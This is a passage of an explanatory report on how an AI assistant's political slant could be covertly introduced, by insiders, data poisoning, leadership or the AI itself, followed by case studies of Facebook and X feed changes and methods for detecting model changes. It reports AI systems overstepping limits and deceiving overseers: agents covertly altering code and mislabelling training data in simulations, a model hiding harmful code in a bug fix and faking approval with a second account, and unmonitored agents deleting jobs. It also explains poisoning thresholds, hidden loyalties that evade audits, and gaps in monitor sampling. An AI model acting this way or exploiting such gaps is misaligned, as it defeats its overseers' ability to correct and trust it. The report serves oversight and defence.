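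| Training data | Permission to add examples; for web text, anyone can publish | Few people, since nobody can read a whole dataset | The life of the model, and perhaps of its successors | Retrain, which is slow and may not fully work |
| Reward signal | Permission to change how training scores answers | The post-training team | The life of the model | Return to an earlier version, then retrain |
| Weights | Permission to replace the released model, plus the computing power to make a new one | The few people with access, and anyone who compares the model with the approved version | Until the next version | Quick, if a trusted copy exists |

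The system prompt is the easiest part of an assistant to change, but also the easiest to check, because one person can read it in a few minutes and recognise a political instruction. Nobody can check a model's weights by reading them, so someone who wants a lasting slant has a reason to introduce it through training, even though a trained model has to go through more tests and more people before release.

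A rollback is also less reliable after a change to training. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT‑4o because it had kept the previous version. If slanted text had entered the pre-training data, every version built on the same base model would have learned from it, and the company might have had no clean version to restore.

### A lone employee

xAI blamed an employee for the February 2025 edit to Grok's system prompt, where a user could find it. An employee in post-training could make a less visible change by altering the instructions for scoring political answers. A badly chosen reward can pass a company's tests by accident, as the thumbs-up signal in GPT‑4o did, and a deliberate tilt might pass too if none of the tests measured political direction. But the employee would have little control over the result, because colleagues could cancel out the tilt with other adjustments, or choose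 another candidate model, without suspecting anything.

### An outside intruder

An outsider can try to influence a model without breaking into the company, by publishing text that the company later collects for training. This is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text it takes. Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

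The behaviour took hold in models of every size tested with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for a large model.

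The result is less alarming for political slant, because a planted document about immigration competes with millions of others on the same subject, whereas a rare trigger phrase has no competition in the training data. The study tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether they would survive realistic post-training. In one of its experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. The number 250 may also not be constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which measured general damage to a model's performance, found that sensitivity to poisoned data depended on the model's size and how far training had progressed.

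In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested something closer to slant in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. It made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training text, and it shifted the models' preferences. After instruction tuning, an early stage of post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the larger ones less than 15%. Even the largest had only 1.3 billion weights, so the trend may not continue to the size of a commercial assistant. The test also measured which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability, and a shift in those probabilities might not show in what it tells a user.

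Graf and colleagues also estimated how much of such text an outsider could get into a training set through public comments on websites. In simulations, about 3.4% of web pages had comments, 72% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13% of pages, a larger share than Wikipedia has in the dataset they studied. Another follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), found that planted behaviour in small models mostly appeared at low rates but that post-training did not reliably remove it.

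Contractors could also alter an assistant, because their ratings of answers are used in training. According to a security blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), roughly 50,000 people did this work for Anthropic over eleven months, and only the firms that supplied them had vetted them. One dishonest rater among 50,000 would have almost no effect, but a coordinated group might. In April 2026 some contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use several of Anthropic's models, including an unreleased one, for about two weeks, though they did not gain access to the weights.

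An intruder could alter the assistant directly only by taking over an employee's permissions or the systems that release updates. Stealing a copy of the weights would not change what the assistant tells users. Several of the protections Anthropic lists, such as limits on how much data can leave its network, mainly guard against theft. They would not stop an intruder with an engineer's permissions from adding one sentence to a prompt.

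### The company's own leadership

Executives can order a change that an employee or intruder would have to hide from the company. Musk says he worked on Grok's system prompt himself, and Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 show that a company can secretly degrade a model's answers as a matter of policy. Those limits were unrelated to politics, but the same kind of decision could introduce a political slant.

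Even a change hidden from the public needs staff to carry it out, and the number depends on the method. One engineer can edit the assistant's prompt, but retraining the model on slanted data usually takes a team, whose members would have to believe an innocent explanation or agree to keep quiet.

In *AI-enabled coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that someone could build an AI system with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users and the law while covertly advancing one person's or group's interests. They consider the leaders of AI projects the most dangerous candidates because they have the most access and authority. One compromised model could also be copied into an entire workforce of AI systems, none of which would refuse an unlawful order the way human officials might.

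A secret loyalty is harder to detect than an ordinary slant, which repeated questions can reveal. An assistant with a secret loyalty could answer almost everything fairly and favour its principal only when it mattered, perhaps in the last week of an election. Davidson and colleagues' argument is about what more capable systems could do, and they present no case of a deployed assistant with such a loyalty. But their reasoning about access also applies to today's assistants, since editing a prompt requires no advanced AI.

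### An AI system that helps build its successors

The fourth possible culprit is the AI itself. Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and people supervised the work. According to Webull, Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

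A model that does that much of the work could write a flaw into the training code, mislabel the examples from which the next model learns, or both. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. The researchers designed these scenarios to find failures, so the results cannot show how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

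A model might also pass on a slant without planning to. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Then they trained a "student" model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes came to prefer cats too. AI companies often train new models on text written by older ones, so a political leaning might spread the same way, through text that no reviewer would think to check for politics.

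Researchers have since found that the effect isn't limited to numerical data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins reworded sentences that attacked them. A student model trained on the reworded attacks still developed a stronger preference for dolphins, so someone inspecting the data would have expected the opposite effect. The original effect required teacher and student to start from the same model, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found a related one that passed between different model families and got past automated checks of the data. Adding clean data may not help either. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), clean examples of the same kind sometimes made a planted trait stronger.

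It is not settled how general these effects are. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the original effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If that is right, a company that retrains all the weights is less at risk. The dispute is hard to resolve for the commercial models in the 2025 experiments because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Those experiments also deliberately planted a strong, simple preference, and a mild political leaning that nobody planted might not be passed on at all.

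### What Anthropic's sabotage reports conclude

Anthropic has published a series of assessments of whether its models might sabotage its work or cause other deliberate harm. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 the following March. It also found several of the supporting claims weak, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

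In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) still rated the risk "very low" for its new model, Mythos 5. Two months later the company raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The main argument for a low rating is that current models are bad at hiding what they do. They struggle to plan without writing down their reasoning, and a model would have to think about sabotage many times to succeed at it, so monitoring should catch it at least once. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi broadly accepts that today's models lack strong covert abilities but doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble. During evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted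 it to look back.

The monitoring has large gaps. One category of internal traffic, in which models use tools through the API, is sampled at a rate of 0.2%, and that is where the incidents behind the higher rating occurred. If each action has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the chance that monitors sample at least one of $k$ harmful actions is

$$1-(1-0.002)^k$$

The chance that the monitor checks at least one harmful action is about 18% if there are 100 and 86% if there are 1,000, and it still has to recognise the action as harmful. A single change to a training file would almost certainly go unnoticed. In another incident, an employee's unmonitored agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic discovered them because of the damage. A slight slant in a dataset causes no such visible damage.

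These ratings also concern catastrophes. thezvi lists eight routes to harm from the August report. The closest to secretly altering a deployed assistant is poisoning the training data of future models, and none is a political slant in answers to the public. A "low" rating is therefore weak evidence about how likely an AI system is to introduce such a slant.

### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor's ability to find a slant or loyalty planted during training may depend on the methods available. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, some teams trained models to have a hidden objective and others, with different levels of access, tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), tools that examine a model's internal activity could recover the objective, but direct questioning never did under realistic conditions.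 Searchers in such an exercise have the advantage of knowing that there is something to find.

In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised that to 58%.

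The tools' success in finding a planted behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. The best tool found more than 80% of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. It helped much less when models had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. Tools for inspecting a model's internals did worse overall than the best prompting tools, a less encouraging result than in the 2025 exercise.

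A broad slant would probably be among the easier changes to detect. The investigator, a small model with a limited budget, reliably identified habits that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery, and identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts using chat alone. These habits were fairly strong, so the results are a poor guide to how well a well-funded team could detect a subtle slant. Narrow loyalties are harder to find. Lamerton and Roger found that questioning almost never exposed one in their small models unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured.

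An alternative is to inspect the training data. An AI monitor in Lamerton and Roger's study picked out planted conversations even when they were a small part of the data. But those conversations openly encouraged harm, while the examples in *Phantom Transfer* looked innocent to its authors. If a company keeps a complete record of its training data, investigators can at least go back and check it once they have a suspicion.

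### Controls on the release pipeline

Requiring a second person's approval is the most direct protection against a lone employee. Suppose one engineer in 1,000 would knowingly release a slanted change. If a second engineer, chosen at random, must read and approve each change, and both would recognise a slant, the chance that both are dishonest is about one in a million. Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to its weights. A company could apply the same rule to system prompts, search rankings and scoring instructions, which are easier to change than weights and can have as much political effect.

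The calculation assumes that the two approvers are independent. They are not if one executive chooses both or can dismiss either, or if an AI system controls two accounts. In a British government test in July 2026, Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards, tried to hide harmful code in a genuine bug fix to a public software project, and used a second account to fake approval. If one copy of a model writes a change and another reviews it, both may also miss the same flaw. At least one approver should be a person who can explain what the change does.

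A related protection is to have different people write a change, choose its tests and decide on its release, because someone who controls all three can pick tests that won't detect the slant. This would hinder an employee or an intruder with one stolen account. It is much weaker against leadership, because all three groups eventually report to the same executives. In April 2025, OpenAI had separate testers but launched an update despite their unease.

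Signed and logged changes help investigators establish what happened. A digital signature ties each change to the account that made it and reveals later tampering. A log records the order of events, and must be outside the control of the people it covers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic switched off the biological-weapons filters for its feedback contractors and stopped the system recording what the filters would have flagged. This went unnoticed through 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It was apparently an accident, but someone acting deliberately would want to disable both the filters and the record.

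A log helps guard against secret changes by a company's leadership only if someone outside the company holds a copy. Executives can order a change that carries a valid signature and every internal approval, so it will look like an ordinary release in the log.

Independent auditors are a stronger check on executives, provided the company cannot choose a friendly auditor or limit what auditors see. They also need proof that the version they tested is the one users get. A signed fingerprint of the weights and prompt, a short code that changes if either is altered, could prove this. Anthropic has taken some steps towards independent review. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewer. According to thezvi, the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

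Outside reviewers can disagree with the company they review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research, but METR could not force the company to change anything. An auditor who reports only to the executives also depends on them to act, even when the finding is about them.

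Whistleblowing is the protection most suited to a change ordered from the top. Much of what is known about the warnings before the flattering GPT‑4o update came from employees. Retraining a model is riskier for a dishonest executive than editing its prompt, because it takes more people, any of whom might object. Whistleblowing works badly when staff see only their own part of the change. It also works badly when an obedient AI system can do work that once required several engineers, because the executive would have fewer people to persuade.

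Anthropic acknowledges that its security is not designed to withstand sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and says no leading AI developer meets that standard. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which does not rely on any one company's controls. Ordinary users can similarly ask two unrelated assistants about a contested question, though assistants trained on much the same web text may share some of the same slant.

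## Changes to the Facebook and X feeds

Social networks were changing what hundreds of millions of people read long before AI assistants had audiences of that size. Facebook and X (called Twitter until July 2023) show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts. A ranking algorithm scores the available posts and puts the highest-scoring ones near the top. Each company can change its scoring for everyone at any time. Researchers have tested the effects on tens of thousands of users, and leaked documents record what some Facebook staff thought of them.

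### Facebook's new formula in January 2018

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. As Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company responded that December with a plan to rank posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change the following month and presented it as a sacrifice, saying people would spend less time on Facebook but the time would be more valuable. He gave less prominence to the fall in engagement, which was an important internal reason for the change.

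Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described Facebook's formula in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook measured its success by these points and arranged the feed to maximise them.

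Suppose a family photo gets 500 likes and 20 significant comments, while a post about race gets 100 likes and 100 significant comments from people arguing with each other. Without the multipliers, the photo earns 500 + 600 = 1,100 points and the post about race earns 100 + 3,000 = 3,100. The published values don't distinguish hostile comments from kind ones. An angry-face emoji counted for as much as five likes, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

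The change worked by Facebook's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and had a mostly positive effect on the number of people using the site each day. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. OpenAI later had a similar problem with GPT‑4o, when rewarding answers that people liked led the model to flatter them.

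### What Facebook's staff knew and when it became public

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. One about white people had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, while videos on ordinary news and articles on animals did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously, and researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new formula favoured.

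Political parties noticed the incentive too and told Facebook about it, as two of the company's researchers reported in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

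These are the parties' own accounts, and a politician who runs a nasty campaign has a reason to blame the algorithm. They also don't show how much angrier Facebook became overall. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have raised tempers anyway. The accounts are more persuasive as evidence that the incentive existed, because publishers, parties in several countries and Facebook's researchers all described it similarly.

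People disagreed at the time about which political side the change favoured. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, thought it was meant to limit conservative videos, and leading Republicans complained to Facebook in June 2018. An outside study described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* found that Republican parties' posts later overtook Democratic parties' posts in engagement, even though Democratic parties posted more often. The researchers said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

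Facebook's staff proposed several fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests suggested that this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for civic and health information in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook did not begin expanding tests of a similar fix for political content until August 2021.

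The Journal published the memos in mid-September 2021, judging by the date of Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). That was three years and eight months after Zuckerberg announced the new formula, and more than two years after the report on the parties. Outsiders had known since the announcement that Facebook was favouring interaction between friends and family, but they had not known the point values or what its own researchers had found.

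A Facebook spokesman replied that ranking changes were not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had grown for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the memos made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded anger. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company also said that engaging with friends and family was better for people than the alternative.

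### The emergency measures of 2020

Around the November 2020 US presidential election, Facebook made 63 temporary changes that it called "break glass" measures. The public still knows little about most of them. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12, drawing on a leaked memo that Jackson had helped write for the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

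Some of the measures reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, estimated by Facebook's software, that it contained hate speech or incitement. A post rated 60% likely to break the rules would lose 60% of its distribution. Another measure demoted posts containing certain words about voter fraud. Facebook withdrew this measure on 30 November, restored it after the attack on the Capitol and ended it again in late January. The company also demoted publishers with low scores for news quality. It stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old and, as far as the public knows, never reversed that decision.

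A rule against false or inflammatory content can affect one political side more than the other, even if the company applies it evenly. During the 2020 election study, 97% of the widely shared political links that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers, according to Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*. Demoting those links would therefore have changed conservatives' feeds more. An AI company that trains its assistant to reject false claims may produce a similar imbalance, and people who believe the claims will probably call it bias.

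### An experiment whose comparison group changed

While Facebook was making these changes, a team of 17 academics and 12 Meta researchers was experimenting on the same feed. The team gave some volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others on the usual algorithm (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

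On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% fewer posts with uncivil language. They also spent less time on the site. Their political knowledge and their views on issues and opposing parties did not change significantly. In one companion experiment, Facebook removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and in another it showed them less from sources they tended to agree with. Political attitudes did not measurably change in either.

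In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the emergency measures had changed the "usual" algorithm partway through the study, so the comparison group had used one version of the feed in October and another after the election. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources had fallen by about 24% while the measures could have been in effect.

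A rough calculation suggests how much this might matter. The experiment found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. (This is the same result as the 68.8% increase, measured from the other side.) Suppose the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall, applied from 3 November to the end of the experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed. They would then have covered 51 of its 91 days. If $U$ is the untrustworthy share in the ordinary algorithmic feed and $C$ is the share in the chronological feed, then

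$$U\times\frac{40 + 51\times 0.76}{91} = 0.591\,C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U \approx 0.68\,C$$

On these assumptions, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, compared with the published 41%. This estimate is only illustrative, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and some of the measures ended before the experiment did. The election may also have increased misinformation, so the effect of the measures could have been larger than 24%.

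The critique is less of a problem for the finding on attitudes. If the emergency measures made the two feeds differ more than usual in untrustworthy content, people's views did not change despite the larger difference. But nobody outside Meta knows how all 63 measures affected other kinds of content, so the results might have been different in an ordinary month.

Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions, replying that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned in their paper that another ranking system might give different results. Meta told Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Thorp decided against a correction but published an editorial with Vinson, *Context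 matters in social media* (2024), so that readers of the paper would know of the concern.

The existence of the measures was public. The Wall Street Journal had reported on the plans in October 2020, and Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* mentioned the measures when the experiments were published. But the paper did not report them. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, said that the researchers had not discussed the subject widely. Meta may well have been open about the measures, but researchers could not learn from a general announcement which change had affected which users on which day.

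The academics had better access than almost anyone before them. Meta paid the research costs but could not censor the results, and the academic lead authors had the final say. The academics still depended on Meta for the feed, much of the data and a reliable account of what "normal" meant. A researcher who compares an AI assistant with its "usual" version over several months also risks relying on a company's inaccurate account of what was usual.

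### Musk's posts on X

In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Elon Musk, who had bought X in October 2022, made engineers work overnight after one of his posts about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. According to the report, their new code made the ranking algorithm boost Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had received more than their normal reach. If the report is right, employees disclosed the change within days, much faster than the Facebook memos emerged.

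A second possible case is harder to judge. On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, collected the public counts of views, reposts and likes on Musk's posts from January to late October 2024. They compared these with counts for a small group of other prominent accounts, and then compared Republican-leaning accounts with Democratic-leaning ones. They looked for a structural break, a date when the usual level of engagement changes so much that a single trend doesn't fit the data before and after it.

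Graham and Andrejevic found a shift in engagement in mid-July. According to Graham, Musk's posts then received 138% more views, 238% more reposts and 186% more likes, much larger increases than for the other accounts. Republican-leaning accounts also gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones. The researchers suggested that X had changed its algorithm in favour of Musk and Republican content.

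The date makes this inference attractive but also weakens it, because any code change around 13 July would have coincided with an assassination attempt and with X owner Elon Musk's endorsement of a presidential candidate. Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest* notes that engagement rose for all the political accounts in the study after that date, possibly because people were more interested in the election. Interest in Musk could easily have risen more than interest in anyone else. The algorithm also promotes posts that people engage with, so it could have turned greater interest into many more views without any change to the code.

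The published percentages are another reason for caution. After the break, each view of a Musk post produced about 20% more likes (2.86 ÷ 2.38) and 42% more reposts (3.38 ÷ 2.38). If X had simply shown his posts to people who cared less about them, likes per view would more likely have fallen. The rise fits a more enthusiastic audience somewhat better, though X could also have directed the posts to people who were likely to approve. Outsiders would need the code, or a log of changes to it, to tell which happened. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* fairly calls the findings preliminary.

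### A randomised test of X's feed

A randomised experiment avoids this problem, because the same news reaches everyone in it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted in the United States in the summer of 2023 without X's help. X lets users choose between a chronological feed and the "For you" feed, where an algorithm ranks posts and adds some from accounts they do not follow. The researchers randomly assigned active users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

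About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of starting to use the algorithm and of stopping separately. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
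|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would make someone in the exact middle more conservative than about 55% of people. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

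Differences between the feeds help explain the shift. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while those by news organisations were 58% less common. A study of Twitter's algorithm from 2016, before Musk bought the company, also found that it favoured right-wing content, so the imbalance may not have been his doing.

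Too little data is not simply the reason that switching the algorithm off had no effect, because that part of the experiment had more than three times as many people as the other. The estimated change in the combined measure of opinion was 0.017 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.045 either way, so a reversal of the 0.12 shift is very unlikely over the same seven weeks.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from whom people follow. Those who tried the algorithm discovered conservative activists and followed them, and a chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows. At the end of the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched. Longtime users of the algorithm presumably followed such accounts already, so turning it off left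 those accounts in their feeds.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. The chronological group had chosen a setting that most users ignore, and they were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference, but the researchers acknowledge that something they could not measure, such as a stronger desire for control, might explain part of it. The opinion shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, who made up about half of the sample. The researchers relied on most participants to report whether they had used the assigned feed. Among those who let software check, 89% had used it.

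In the 2020 Facebook experiment, Guess and colleagues also took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, and found no change in their attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same on X, even though the algorithm there did change the opinions of people who were new to it. The Facebook result is therefore only weak evidence that Facebook's algorithm never affected anyone's politics. Facebook's algorithm may still have had less effect than X's, since only 13.5% of the content in participants' Facebook feeds was political, compared with about half of the posts on X.

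Even a good experiment of this kind misses some effects, because it changes the feed for only a few thousand people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking algorithm can also affect attitudes by changing what people choose to post. For example, the Polish party that turned to negative posts would have reached people in both halves of an experiment, so comparing the halves would have missed much of the posts' effect.

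### What carries over to assistants

A few engineers at Facebook could change the feed ranking for nearly three billion people, just as a few at an AI company can change an assistant's default model or system prompt. In both cases the company decides what counts as success, and some staff at both Facebook and OpenAI objected to the side effects of that choice.

Facebook announced its 2018 formula the day it made the change, but kept its researchers' findings about the effects private for years. An AI company could similarly publish a release note for every update and leave out an internal test that found a political shift. OpenAI now publishes some unfavourable test results with its updates, which is better than Facebook did, but none of those tests measure political slant.

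Researchers who study social media feeds or AI assistants depend on company data. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (CSMaP, 2025) notes that experiments on a platform generally need the company's cooperation, which it seldom gives. Researchers can also lose access they already have. By 2024, Facebook had gone two years without updating the dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used, and X and Reddit had restricted access to their data. The EU's Digital Services Act could help if regulators enforce it properly, but it was written for platforms, before assistants became a main source of answers for so many people.

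Rolling back a feed also has limits that may apply to assistants. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, people who switched off X's algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to. ChatGPT has no accounts to follow, but an assistant's memory may carry notes from a slanted conversation into later ones, and a person may keep an opinion after forgetting where it came from. The X experiment did not test assistants, but it makes such lasting effects plausible.

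### Where the comparison breaks down

A feed selects from what other people have written, while an assistant writes the answer itself. X can promote an argument against immigration only if somebody has posted one, and readers can see who posted it and judge them accordingly. An assistant can write the argument on request, adapt it to what the user has just said and answer objections, in the same even tone it uses for uncontroversial topics. That probably makes a slanted answer harder to recognise than a slanted feed. Experiments on chatbots can test whether it is also more persuasive.

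A feed has greater reach in another respect, because it shows political posts to people who came for football scores. An assistant mostly discusses politics when a user raises the subject, so a slant limited to political questions would not affect users who never ask any. But users who do ask may be undecided and looking for help, and so easier to influence than someone scrolling past a post.

Feeds also leave many more public traces than chats with an assistant do. Graham and Andrejevic could study X from Australia because posts carry visible counts of views and likes, and Gauthier and colleagues could see whom participants followed. A conversation with ChatGPT has no view count, and only the user and the company have a copy. Volunteers could share their chats, much as several hundred participants on X ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their feeds. But people tell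 assistants about their health and marriages, so many would refuse, and those who agreed might not be typical.

Outside investigators can test an assistant much more easily than a feed. Anyone can open a new account, ask the same question a thousand times and compare the answers with last month's. A feed depends on whom the user follows and what other people posted that day, so nobody can repeat yesterday's test exactly. Testing an assistant shows what it would say, but finding out what it has actually told people is harder.

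## How small a change outsiders can detect

Researchers can repeatedly ask an assistant the same questions to check whether it has changed and whether its answers have moved towards one side. Checking for any change is now inexpensive and can detect very small differences, at least through the interfaces developers use. Checking for a move towards one side can take thousands of answers. There is less evidence on whether ordinary users would notice a slant without running any test.

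### Watching the probabilities

Some providers' APIs return a model's text along with the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. Outsiders can use these to detect changes that are hard to see in the text. If an update lowers the probability of the most likely word from 60% to 55%, the model will still usually write that word, but the drop will appear in the log probability.

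Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, with the log probabilities. Repeat this a number of times, because the load on the servers makes the values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model.
2. Collect a second batch in the same way later.
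3. Average each token's log probability within each batch, then measure how far apart the two averages are.
4. Shuffle the replies from both batches into two random groups, many times over, and repeat the calculation. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two batches, and $m$ different tokens appeared, the gap is

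$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The prompt can be meaningless because further training usually alters all of a model's weights, so training on one subject slightly shifts the probabilities on others. In trials on five small models, the monitor could detect as little as one step of training on a single conversation. Running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT‑4.1. An earlier project that ran ordinary benchmarks on five models four times a day closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

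Chauvin and colleagues then tested 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is the address developers use to reach a particular model from a particular provider. The researchers used a stricter rule this time, comparing each day's replies with the next day's and flagging a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, which anyone can download and host.

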